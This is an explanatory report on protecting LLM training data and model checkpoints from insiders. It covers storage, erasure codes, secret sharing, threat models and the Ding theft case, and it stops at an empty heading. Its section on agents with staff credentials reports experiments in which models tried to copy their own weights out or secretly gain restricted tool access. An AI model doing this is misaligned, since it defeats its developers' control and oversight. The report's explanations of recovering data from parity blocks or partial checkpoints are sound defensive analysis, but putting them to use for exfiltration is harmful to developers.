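# Protecting training data and model checkpoints from insiders who can read storage and repair traffic

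## What does a training cluster store, send and repair?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers using trillions of words of text. The program repeatedly predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the real word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The largest models have more weights than any single processor can hold, so developers train them on a cluster of hundreds or thousands of machines, each with several graphics processors (GPUs). Fast networks connect the machines, which also share storage. A training run takes weeks or months.

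During training, the cluster holds many copies of the training data, which may include licensed or private text, and of the partly trained model. Anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without having paid for the training. Outsiders may break in to steal the data or the weights, but some people who already work inside the cluster, or who hold a worker's credentials, can read disks, memory or network traffic as part of the job. What they can learn depends on where the data are stored and when they are moved.

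### One run, from storage to GPUs and back

Lablup, whose software managed the cluster, gives an unusually full account of a single training run in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the developer Upstage trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 machines with eight GPUs each, with three more machines in reserve. Five organisations operated the cluster together: Upstage, the telecoms company SK Telecom, Lablup, the chip maker Nvidia and the storage vendor VAST Data.

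When a training session starts, the machines read the training text and the latest checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, from shared storage. In this run, they read at a combined rate of about 230 GB per second, and each machine filled about 200 GB of its own memory over some 25 minutes. After that, the machines read the text from memory, and the storage network carried almost no traffic except for short bursts when the run saved a new checkpoint.

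GPUs exchange data constantly during training because developers have to divide the work among them. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways to divide it. In data parallelism, several groups of GPUs each hold the whole model and work on different text. Each group computes gradients from its text (for every weight, a number giving the direction and size of the change to make), and the groups must combine these before the next step. They do this with a collective operation, a joint exchange among processors. The one that sums gradients across all of them is called all-reduce. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across GPUs, while pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different machines. In both, the GPUs also pass along activations, the intermediate results that the model computes from its input text. To save memory, developers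 can also spread the weights, gradients and optimizer records of one model copy over many GPUs. In the Solar Open run, six groups of ten machines worked in parallel, and each group held one copy.

These flows use different wires. Inside a machine, the GPUs communicate over Nvidia's NVLink. Gradients travel between machines over InfiniBand, a network for high-performance computing, at up to 3.2 terabits per second for each machine. Checkpoints and training data use a separate storage network of 200 gigabits per second, and management traffic uses a third network. Upstage and its partners kept these networks physically separate so that one kind of traffic would not slow another. As a result, a tap on the storage network would capture checkpoints and training text but not gradients.

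To save a checkpoint, each machine copies its part of the model from GPU memory to a buffer in main memory, then sends it to the file server. One save wrote 1,295 GB to the server and, by Lablup's estimate, took about 18 seconds in the main phase of training. Reading everything back after a failure took a median of 31 minutes.

That delay is one reason why newer designs keep extra copies closer to the GPUs. Han and colleagues use three places: the machine's main memory, the memory of a neighbouring machine in the same rack, and remote storage. They save small records of recent changes to the two memories often, and full checkpoints to remote storage less often. They tested this on only 16 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system used in production on jobs of up to 9,600 GPUs. That system saves each GPU's share of the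 checkpoint to main memory and local disk, and copies it to another machine. It picks a machine outside the GPU's parallel groups, because it removes a whole group after some faults and would otherwise lose the original and the backup together.

Cloud customers can rent the same arrangement. AWS's *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) describes a service that saves frequent checkpoints in main memory and occasional ones in S3, Amazon's storage service. The service also copies the data to adjacent machines automatically, according to AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing*. AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* lists the nine network ports that must be open on every compute node for this. Under any of these designs, a machine's memory contains part of a neighbour's checkpoint as well as its own, and that part has crossed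 the network.

### Fourteen bytes for every parameter

A checkpoint is much larger than the model that users eventually run. During training, the GPUs compute with 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes each. Changes from one step to the next are often too small to record in that format, so the training software also keeps a full-precision copy at 4 bytes per weight. Training also uses an optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes. The most common one, Adam, keeps two running averages (or moments) for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each.

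| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | For a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Full-precision weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two moments | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Han and colleagues give the same sum, 2 bytes plus 12 per parameter. The checkpoint test in the MLPerf storage benchmark, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, implies the same ratio. Its model of 8 billion parameters makes a checkpoint of 105 GB, of which 90 GB are optimizer state (counting the full-precision weights), and 90/105 equals 12/14. For its largest model, nominally of a trillion parameters, MLCommons gives a checkpoint size of 15 TB in one place and 18 TB in its *Benchmark Suite Results*. The model is probably larger than its label. The layer dimensions in a presentation by OpenSFS (2026), a body that promotes open-source file systems, imply roughly 1.2 trillion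 parameters, which at 14 bytes each would make about 17 TB.

The Solar Open run stored 1,295 GB on a file server for 102 billion parameters, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, which is a little under the textbook figure. The software may have left out the 2-byte weights, since a restart can recompute them from the 4-byte ones, but that alone would lower the total to 12 bytes.

Training cannot resume properly without the optimizer state, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) states explicitly. *BitSnap* (2025) reports compressing the model's weights 16-fold and the optimizer state 2-fold, which would reduce the 14 TB to about 6 TB. Someone who only wants to use the model needs just the 2 TB of working weights.

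### How often a run saves

Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days. The median interval between them was 2.23 hours in the main phase of training, then 3.32 and 1.36 hours in two later phases with longer texts. Most of the copies seem to have stayed on disk, so anyone who could read the storage server would have found the model at hundreds of stages of its training. All 523 checkpoints, at about 1.3 TB each, would take up about 680 TB, and storage use grew by about 510 TB over the same period, mainly because of checkpoint files.

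The checkpoint interval is a compromise, because each save stalls the GPUs but saving less often means repeating more work after a failure. A rule of thumb called the Young/Daly formula puts the best interval at √(2δM), where δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. With δ = 18 seconds and M = 56.2 hours, the Solar Open run should have saved every 45 minutes, about three times as often as it did in its main phase. MLCommons instead uses a rule of about 20 checkpoints between failures, which the run met with 25.

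Larger clusters fail more often, so both rules require more frequent saves. Meta's Llama 3 run, on some 16,000 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of that size should save a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes, and one with 100,000 processors every 1.5 minutes. At the latter rate, its 15 TB model would produce more than 14 petabytes of checkpoints a day. These intervals come from a model of failures, not from measurements of what operators do. Operators seem to set intervals more by habit. Wan and colleagues cite intervals of 30 minutes or 100 training steps for saves to remote storage, and *BitSnap* gives "every few hundred iterations". In slides on checkpoint traffic, Lockwood found that cluster size explained 2% of the variance in checkpoint intervals and model size 8%, while 63% was unexplained.

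Copies in memory hardly slow training, so they can be made more often than conventional saves. For the largest Llama 3 model, *Checkmate* (2025) estimates that the best interval for conventional saves is 32 steps, and that the run would still lose over 300,000 GPU hours to saving and repeated work. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues save after every step and slow training by less than 0.9%. A system like theirs sends a new copy of the training state between machines at every step.

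### Replication and erasure codes

A storage system has to keep data intact when machines and disks break. The simplest method is replication, which stores complete copies of the data on different machines. With three copies, for example, any two of the machines can fail without data loss, but the system needs three times the storage.

An erasure code gets more protection out of the same space. An (n, k) code spreads a file over n storage nodes (each one machine or drive) so that any k of them are enough to recover it. For example, a file might consist of two symbols, a and b, each a number from 0 to 4, with arithmetic done modulo 5 (keeping only the remainder after division by 5). Four nodes store the following.

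| Node | Content | If a = 3 and b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 3 |
| 2 | b | 4 |
| 3 | a + b | 2 |
| 4 | a + 2b | 1 |

Any two nodes are enough to recover the file. If only nodes 3 and 4 survive, subtracting node 3's number from node 4's gives b = 1 − 2 = −1, which is 4 modulo 5, and then a = 2 − 4 = −2, which is 3. Recovering b from nodes 1 and 4 requires dividing by 2, which modulo 5 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 2 × 3 = 6 leaves remainder 1. Every number except 0 has such a multiplier modulo 5, which is why codes use this kind of arithmetic. Replication with the same four nodes would store a twice and b twice, and would lose half the file if both copies of a failed.

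*A Solution to the Network Challenges of Data Recovery* (Rashmi, Shah and colleagues, 2013) describes Facebook's data warehouse, which kept its busiest data in three copies. Data that nobody had accessed for three months was stored using a larger Reed–Solomon code, with 10 blocks of data and 4 blocks of extra sums, or (14, 10) in the notation used here. This code survives the loss of any four blocks and takes 1.4 times the size of the data, while three copies take 3 times the size and survive two losses.

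Spreading a file this way does not hide it. Node 1 stores a unchanged, and in the Facebook system 10 of every 14 blocks are plain pieces of the file.

### Repair

When a node fails permanently, the system must rebuild its content on a replacement node, or the next few failures will destroy the file. This rebuilding is called a repair. The surviving nodes that send data for it are called helper nodes, and all the data the replacement downloads from them is called repair traffic.

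With replication, the replacement copies what it needs from one helper. The checkpointing systems above do this when a machine fails and its replacement fetches the lost part of the training state from the memory of the neighbour that held the backup. Erasure codes need more traffic. To rebuild the symbol a in the example, the replacement can download b from node 2 and a + b from node 3, then subtract. It downloads two symbols, as much data as the whole file, to store one.

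Repairs generate a lot of traffic on a large system. In Facebook's data warehouse, which had a few thousand machines, a median of more than 50 machines a day were unavailable for over 15 minutes. In February 2013, one of the warehouse's two clusters rebuilt a median of 95,500 coded blocks a day, which moved more than 180 TB between racks. That is nearly 2 GB of traffic for each rebuilt block of at most 256 MB. Of the 14-block groups with missing blocks, 98% were missing exactly one. These figures are thirteen years old and come from a data warehouse, so we can't use them to estimate how often an AI cluster in 2026 needs repairs. The much smaller Solar Open cluster recorded 17 failures of all kinds in 55 days, and many of those didn't require rebuilding stored data. But the ratio of traffic to rebuilt data is set by the erasure code, so a system that uses the same code today has the same ratio.

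Codes designed for repair can do better. Pawar, El Rouayheb and Ramchandran (2010), in *Securing Dynamic Distributed Storage Systems against Eavesdropping and Adversarial Attacks*, give an example with a file of four symbols, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, on four nodes that store two symbols each. Any two nodes suffice to recover the file. Node 1 fails. A simple repair would download all four symbols from two helpers, but here the replacement asks all three survivors for one symbol each and receives

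- b₁ + b₂
- a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂
- a₁ + 4a₂ + 2b₁ + 2b₂

Subtracting the first from the second gives a₁ + a₂, and subtracting it twice from the third gives a₁ + 4a₂. The replacement stores these two results. They differ from what node 1 held, but any two of the four nodes are still enough to recover the file. The repair takes three symbols of traffic instead of four.

Codes of this type are called regenerating codes. Each node stores α symbols, and a replacement node receives β symbols from each of d helpers. Here α = 2, d = 3 and β = 1. The replacement receives dβ = 3 symbols and keeps 2, so an insider who reads its incoming traffic sees one more symbol than an insider who reads only its storage.

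### Encryption, perfect secrecy and secret sharing

Encryption scrambles data using a key, a string of random bits, so that only someone with the key can unscramble it. The strength of this guarantee depends on the encryption method.

The strongest form of scrambling, called perfect secrecy, makes the scrambled data statistically independent of the original, so a reader without the key learns nothing even with unlimited computing power and time. For a single symbol s from 0 to 4, this can be done by drawing a random number r from 0 to 4, each equally likely, and storing s + r modulo 5. If the reader sees a 2, then s may be 0 (with r = 2), 1 (with r = 1), or any of the other three values, and each is exactly as probable as it was before the reader looked. The key must be as long as the data and can be used only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no method achieves perfect secrecy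 with a shorter key. A 14 TB checkpoint therefore needs 14 TB of random key, which must also be stored securely.

Everyday encryption provides only computational secrecy. The encrypted data determine the original, but finding it without the key would take an infeasible amount of computation. The standard method, AES, can protect the same 14 TB with a 32-byte key, and trying every possible key would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, so confidence in AES rests on the failure of many cryptographers to find one in more than twenty years.

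Perfect secrecy is also possible with no key to look after, provided that the reader sees only some of the storage nodes. Adi Shamir showed how in 1979, with a method known as secret sharing. Take a secret s and a random number r, again modulo 5, and give four nodes one share each:

s + r,  s + 2r,  s + 3r,  s + 4r

With s = 3 and r = 4, the shares are 2, 1, 0 and 4. Someone who reads the second node finds the 1, so he knows that s + 2r = 1 and can go through the possibilities.

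| If s were | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| then r would be | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Every value of s fits with exactly one value of r, and all values of r were equally likely, so he has learned nothing about s from the share. If he also reads the first node, he can compute the secret. The difference of the two shares gives r = 1 − 2 = −1, which is 4 modulo 5, and so s = 2 − 4 = −2, which is 3. He can recover s from any two of the four shares in the same way. The shares are points on a straight line with intercept s and slope r. Two points determine the line, but a single point lies on one line for every possible s. To protect the secret from someone who can read two nodes, one can add a second random number q and use the curve s + rx + qx² for x = 1 to 4, which takes three points to determine.

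The first two shares, s + r and s + 2r, have the same form as nodes 3 and 4 of the erasure code, with s in place of a and r in place of b. Shamir's scheme is also a (4, 2) erasure code, in which random noise replaces half the file and no node stores the secret itself. It still survives the loss of any two nodes, but the four nodes together hold one symbol of data instead of two.

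## How does an insider differ from a passive eavesdropper?

Shamir's scheme protects a secret as long as the reader sees fewer shares than are needed to recover it. In 1984, Lawrence Ozarow and Aaron Wyner studied the same kind of protection on a communication line, in a model they called the wire-tap channel II. According to *Information-theoretically Secure Regenerating Codes for Distributed Storage* (Shah, Rashmi and Kumar, 2011), an eavesdropper in this model can listen to any symbols on a noise-free line, up to a fixed number, and learn essentially nothing about the message.

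For example, suppose a sender wants to get a secret s past someone who can read two symbols out of every three. Working modulo 5 again, she draws two random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and sends

r₁,  r₂,  s − r₁ − r₂

With s = 3, r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 2, the line carries 4, 2 and 2. The receiver adds them to get 8, which is 3 modulo 5. A wiretapper who reads the first and last symbols learns only that the secret is 1 plus the symbol he missed. That symbol is random, so he learns nothing about the secret, just like someone who reads only one of Shamir's shares.

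The receiver has no key, so his only advantage over the wiretapper is that he gets all three symbols. The wiretapper can choose which two he reads, but he can't read the third, holds no keys and doesn't change anything. People who work inside a training cluster may be able to read everything, obtain keys or change data.

### From wires to nodes

Someone who gets into a storage node can immediately read everything on it, plus any data that arrives while they have access. In the earlier repair example, tapping one helper's link yields one symbol, reading a node's disk yields two, and reading all the traffic for the repair yields three.

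Earlier research on secure networks mostly studied tapped links, but Pawar and colleagues studied compromised nodes, which are generally a harder problem. For an arbitrary network with tapped nodes, even calculating how much data it can carry secretly is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Storage systems are more regular, and Pawar and colleagues used this to find exact answers for an important class of them.

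They also let the intruder choose which nodes to read and when, up to a total of ℓ, with replacement nodes counted as new nodes. He can therefore ignore a node until it fails, then watch its replacement download data from the helpers. But ℓ is a limit for the whole life of the system, and it must be smaller than k, the number of nodes that are enough to recover the file. In the example k is 2, so the theory can protect the file only from someone who reads a single node in all that time, and an employee with a year of access could easily read more.

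An insider who reads a node's disk again after a repair may learn something new, depending on the type of repair. Under exact repair, the replacement node stores the same content as the lost one, so a second read adds nothing. If the replacement stores something different, a second read can reveal more. Elmahdy, Kleckler and Mohajer (2022) write in *Secure Determinant Codes for Distributed Storage Systems* that exact repair is preferred in practice because the file recovery procedure then stays the same over time.

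These models leave out repeated saves. Pawar and colleagues consider one file, stored once, while a training run saves a new checkpoint every few hours, and successive checkpoints usually hold similar weights. If the nodes hold plain pieces of each checkpoint, an insider could copy one node's piece today and another node's piece after the next save, then combine them into something close to a complete model. Secret sharing prevents this if the software draws new random numbers for every save, because a different random number then hides each copied share. If the software reuses the old numbers, a symbol that hasn't changed between the two saves is no safer than if the insider had copied both shares from the same save.

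### Readers of content and readers of repairs

The theory defines two kinds of reader. A *content reader* sees what a node stores. A *repair reader* sees everything that helpers send to a node when it is rebuilt, and therefore also what the node stores, since the node computes its content from that traffic.

Elmahdy and colleagues call content readers Type I and repair readers Type II, and define secrecy using mutual information, I(S; E), which measures how much the observations E reduce a reader's uncertainty about the secret S. It is zero exactly when S and E are statistically independent. For a content reader, E is the content of any ℓ nodes. For a repair reader, E is the repair data sent to any ℓ nodes by all possible helpers, which can number more than the d helpers used in a single repair because a node may fail several times and get help from different nodes each time. A code is secure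 if I(S; E) = 0 for every choice of the ℓ nodes. A code that is secure against repair readers is also secure against content readers of the same nodes, but the reverse doesn't hold.

A real insider may be a content reader of some nodes and a repair reader of others, and Shah and colleagues allow for both. In their example, some nodes are in a network the intruder owns, so he can listen through many failures and repairs, while others are exposed only briefly.

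From here on, an insider reads only the content of ℓ₁ nodes, and both the content and the repair traffic of ℓ₂ other nodes. No secrecy is possible unless the total, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂, is less than k. The literature uses other symbols, which translate as follows.

| Model | Original notation | Notation here |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | ℓ nodes in total, ℓ′ of them with repair traffic | ℓ₁ = ℓ − ℓ′, ℓ₂ = ℓ′ |
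| Pawar and colleagues | ℓ | ℓ₁ = 0, ℓ₂ = ℓ |
| Elmahdy and colleagues, Type I | ℓ | ℓ₁ = ℓ, ℓ₂ = 0 |
| Elmahdy and colleagues, Type II | ℓ | ℓ₁ = 0, ℓ₂ = ℓ |

Elmahdy and colleagues also mention a type of reader, studied by Kruglik, who can see a few symbols on every node in the system. Neither ℓ₁ nor ℓ₂ describes this reader, who resembles someone who can sample small amounts of data from the whole cluster, for instance through a monitoring tool.

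### Knowledge, keys and accomplices

An engineer knows how the storage system works, including which code it uses and how it repairs nodes. This knowledge gives an insider no advantage here, because all three groups of researchers assume that the intruder has it, along with unlimited computing power. Secrecy comes entirely from the random numbers mixed into the data.

Somebody has to draw those numbers, though, and the machine that mixes them in holds the plain data while doing it. Pawar and colleagues treat this machine as a trusted source that distributes the file and then sends nothing more. In a cluster, it would be one of the GPU machines, and it would repeat the job at the next save. They also rely on a reserve of trusted nodes that take over when several nodes fail at once. Employees of the same company would run both the source and the reserve.

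If the data are encrypted, an insider may already hold the key, or his job may entitle him to request it. The protection encryption offers against him therefore depends on key custody, meaning who or what can use the keys. With secret sharing there is no key to steal, but anyone who can contact k nodes as a legitimate user can recover the file.

Shah and colleagues assume that eavesdroppers don't collude. Two people who each read one of Shamir's shares could break this assumption by talking to each other. A designer can allow for this by choosing ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ to cover all the nodes that a colluding group could read between them, but it is difficult to estimate the size of that group.

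Physical access also allows attacks that these models don't cover. Their nodes have stored content and incoming messages, but no memory chips or circuit boards that someone could probe while the machine is computing. Such attacks matter most for hardware that is supposed to keep its operator out.

### Intruders who alter data

An insider who can read a node can often write to it as well. Pawar and colleagues describe an intruder by two numbers, the ℓ nodes he reads and the b nodes he can alter, and consider three cases:

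- A passive eavesdropper reads ℓ nodes and alters none, so b = 0.
- An omniscient adversary knows the whole file and the content of every node, and alters b nodes, where 2b must be less than k.
- A limited-knowledge adversary reads ℓ nodes and alters b of those same nodes, so b is at most ℓ.

The omniscient adversary is a worst case for sabotage. He already knows all the data, so defenses can only aim to let users recover the correct file. The limited-knowledge adversary is closer to a real employee with control of a few machines. Either can corrupt data on nodes he does not control, because an altered node sends wrong data when it helps with a repair, and the replacement node stores the error.

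### Who fits which model

These numbers correspond roughly to roles in a cluster. Each role's access depends on how the cluster's operators set up permissions, so the table shows what would be typical without special protection.

| Role | What he can reach | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator | The content of every node he manages, often with the right to change it | Content reader with ℓ₁ up to n; b up to n |
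| Network operator | Traffic through his switches, including repairs | Repair reader; ℓ₂ grows with each rebuilt node |
| Data-centre technician | The drives and machines he handles | Content reader with small ℓ₁, growing over time |
| Cloud provider | Machines, storage and network | ℓ₂ and b up to n |
| Researcher with job rights | Whole files, through ordinary software | Legitimate user |
| Software agent with staff credentials | Whatever the credentials open | Same as the employee |

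Codes with perfect secrecy can protect data only from people who reach fewer than k nodes. The technician is the insider most likely to stay under that limit. If a system needs ten nodes to recover a file and he takes home one failed drive, a suitable code can ensure that he learns nothing from it. An administrator who manages all the nodes exceeds the limit, but operators could split the nodes among several administrators who can't use each other's accounts. Such a split is at least conceivable for the Solar Open cluster, which several organisations ran together, though people who cooperate every day may also collude.

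Every save sends a complete checkpoint across the storage network, so the network operator doesn't have to wait for a failure. If the traffic is unencrypted and passes through equipment he controls, he can record the whole model without reading any disk. Secret sharing helps against him only if the shares are already mixed with random numbers when they leave the GPU machines and he can't watch all the routes they take.

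A researcher who needs the checkpoint for his work is like the intended receiver in Ozarow and Wyner's wiretap model, rather than the eavesdropper, because the storage system is designed to give him the file.

### Linwei Ding

In the best-documented case of an insider stealing AI technology, the insider had legitimate access. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for running GPUs in its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to confidential information about the machines, the software and the AI models they supported. An indictment's details are allegations, and a guilty verdict doesn't confirm every one of them.

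Google had many of the usual defences. It restricted the most sensitive information to staff with relevant duties, required two-factor authentication, logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and monitored data leaving its network. Prosecutors alleged that between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, Ding got round these measures by copying material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop. According to the indictment, he then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to his personal Google Cloud account.

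Google first noticed a different upload, which Ding made from China on 2 December 2023. Six days later, he told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. Google suspended his access only after it learned, on 29 December, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of his own start-up, Zhisuan. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. Video from the office entrance showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China.

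A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole more than 2,000 pages on Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Ding had already signed the statement for Google when he downloaded the material to his own computer, which the department says was less than two weeks before he resigned.

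In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

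None of the models above describes Ding well. In Ozarow and Wyner's model, the wiretapper sees less than the legitimate receiver, but Ding was a legitimate receiver. Pawar, Shah, Elmahdy and their colleagues all limit the number of nodes that a reader can reach, but this limit is irrelevant to someone whose office software fetches whole documents for him, however Google's storage spread them over its disks. The assumption that intruders don't collude is also doubtful here, because a colleague helped to hide Ding's absence by scanning his badge, although as far as the indictment goes, the colleague gave him no data.

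Models of adversaries who alter data don't fit Ding's case any better. Like the omniscient adversary, he could read what he wanted, but the charges are about copying, and he had no need to change anything. The unlimited computing power that theorists assume eavesdroppers have would not have helped him either.

The Ding case is weaker evidence about checkpoints. The Justice Department described trade secrets about chips, networks and software, and did not mention model weights or training data. A thousand documents can pass through a notes application unnoticed, but 2 TB of weights would need another route and would probably stand out more in the logs. However, Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads, and nobody acted on them for 19 months.

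### Software agents with staff credentials

AI developers now give similar access to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that models used inside these companies often have access to training infrastructure, model weights and security controls. Companies usually use their newest models internally before anyone outside can examine them. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues treat employees and AI models as separate threats, either of which can lead to an unauthorised copy of the weights outside the company.

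An AI agent can count as an insider risk without wanting anything. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government's definition covers harm that someone with authorised access does "wittingly or unwittingly". But most of the official rules they reviewed were written for persons or personnel, so an agent may fall outside them. By contrast, Delaney and colleagues note that developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect against insider threats that explicitly include models copying themselves out or committing sabotage.

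Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy their own weights elsewhere or secretly gain access to restricted tools. Most of this evidence comes from artificial tests, and they caution that models won't necessarily behave this way in normal use. They still consider the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff.

One important difference for shared storage is that a developer can run hundreds of copies of the same model at once, each with its own account. Suppose the operators let every account read fewer than k nodes, assuming that separate employees rarely conspire. Copies of one model are likely to respond to the same situation in the same way, and they may be able to exchange messages as part of their work. When setting ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the operators would therefore have to treat all the copies as a single reader and count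 every node they can reach together.

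## What can be learned from a checkpoint, a single storage node or gradient traffic?

The contents of the nodes an insider can reach matter more than their number. A complete checkpoint, one storage drive and a tap on the GPU network give him very different information, and the checkpoint's value is the most obvious.

### A model without its service

Developers of the largest models usually sell access through a public service, where they can refuse requests, screen answers, limit each customer's use and close accounts. These controls run on the developer's machines, so they do not restrict someone who runs a copy of the weights on other machines. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the effects of that training are part of the weights. But someone who has the weights can undo much of that training with a short round of fine-tuning (extra training on a small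 set of chosen examples). Developers usually add this safety training after the main phase, so most checkpoints from the middle of a run never had it.

Running the model also costs far less than training it. The 2 TB of working weights for a trillion-parameter model fit in the memory of four machines with eight 80 GB GPUs each. A thief who also had the optimizer state could resume training from the checkpoint.

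### Training text inside the weights

The weights also contain some of the model's training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books 14 open-weight models had memorized. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several of these models had trained on. The researchers sampled half of the 200 at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular novels and books by authors who had sued Meta.

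Cooper and colleagues cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. They then computed the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of 50 probabilities, so it is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of every token. At 90% certainty per token, it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They count a passage as extracted if the probability is at least 0.1%, which means one success in a thousand attempts. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the Llama models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to 0.1%.

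The table gives the share of each book that lies inside an extracted passage, using two stricter thresholds.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at 1% | The same book, at 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

At the basic threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96% of the Harry Potter book. Given a few words from the first line, it reproduced nearly the whole text. This book is an extreme case, as the same model's extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%. Models of similar size also differ widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B.

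These results are of limited use to an insider who wants private training data, because the test requires the original text. Without it, he can't easily tell which of the model's answers are genuine. The most heavily memorised books are often popular ones, and passages that many websites repeat turn up in several companies' models. A licensed archive or a medical record that appears once in the training data is probably memorised less, like *Sandman Slim*. Longer prompts do help, however. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompts grew from 50 tokens to 800, so someone who already has most of a document may be able to get the rest. The low figures may also not hold for 2026 models, because larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones, and newer Llama versions more than older ones of similar size.

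An insider with the weights can also compute the exact probability of any text in a single pass, which most public services don't allow. A very high probability for a long, unusual passage is good evidence that the passage was in the training data.

Other methods try to infer the general character of the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) compares a model before and after fine-tuning to find text similar to the fine-tuning data. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in the training mix, which developers often keep secret. Its tests include GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards. An insider with access to a checkpoint archive can compare many more versions of a model than the two that outsiders usually get.

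### Plain pieces and sums

A storage node is a much better source of training text than the weights are. Many erasure codes are systematic, meaning that some nodes store pieces of the file unchanged, as nodes 1 and 2 do in the four-node example. On such a node, a 256 MB block, the largest size in Facebook's system, holds about 40 million words of plain English that anyone with read access can read directly.

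The remaining nodes are parity nodes, which store sums of pieces. Node 3 stores a + b, which was 2 in the example, so anyone who reads it learns one equation about the file. If all pairs of a and b were equally likely beforehand, they still know nothing about a alone, because b hides it as the random number r hides the secret in Shamir's scheme.

But b is part of the file, so he may know or guess it. If b comes from a public web page and equals 4, he subtracts it from 2 and finds a = 3. He can recover a private block in the same way from a parity block that combines it with nine blocks of public text. If the other blocks contain only zeros, the parity block is a copy of the private one, perhaps multiplied by a known number.

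Sums of ordinary text are also risky because text is so predictable. By Shannon's rough estimate, English carries about one bit of information per letter, while a computer typically stores a letter in eight bits. If two texts are added together, the reader therefore sees eight bits for about every two unknown bits, which is usually enough to separate the texts in principle. A sum of ten texts, as in Facebook's code, has about ten unknown bits for every eight the reader sees, so one parity block probably isn't enough, but two from the same group could be. Weights are much harder to separate because they are far less predictable than letters.

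### Part of a checkpoint

A fragment of a checkpoint can hold much less or much more of the checkpoint's value than its share of the bytes. The arguments here are based on reasoning, not experimental results.

A language model passes each token through all its layers in order. Suppose ten nodes each store a tenth of the layers. Someone who reads one node gets a few layers that only turn one list of numbers into another, so he can't get any text out of them. Even nine nodes don't give him a working model, although he could probably train replacements for the missing layers at a fraction of the original cost. Storage systems may also cut files into blocks without regard to layers. A 256 MB block holds 128 million 16-bit weights, which is about 1/8,000 of a trillion-parameter model and may be only part of one matrix.

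Some parts of a checkpoint are more useful to an insider than others. The working weights take only two of the 14 bytes per parameter. If the software saves them in their own files, an insider who copies those files has the entire model in 14% of the checkpoint's bytes. The optimizer's moments take eight bytes, or 57%, and are useless for running the model. Small files can also matter, since a list of the matrices and their dimensions reveals the model's design.

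If the developer fine-tuned a public model, a thief who has only part of the fine-tuned model can fill the gaps with the public weights. An experiment designed for another purpose gives this some support. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and tried to reconstruct text using a copy of its first six layers. They recovered 94.8% of tokens with the fine-tuned layers and 94.2% with the original public layers. The fine-tuning was very light, though, using only 128 short passages.

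### Reading text from activations

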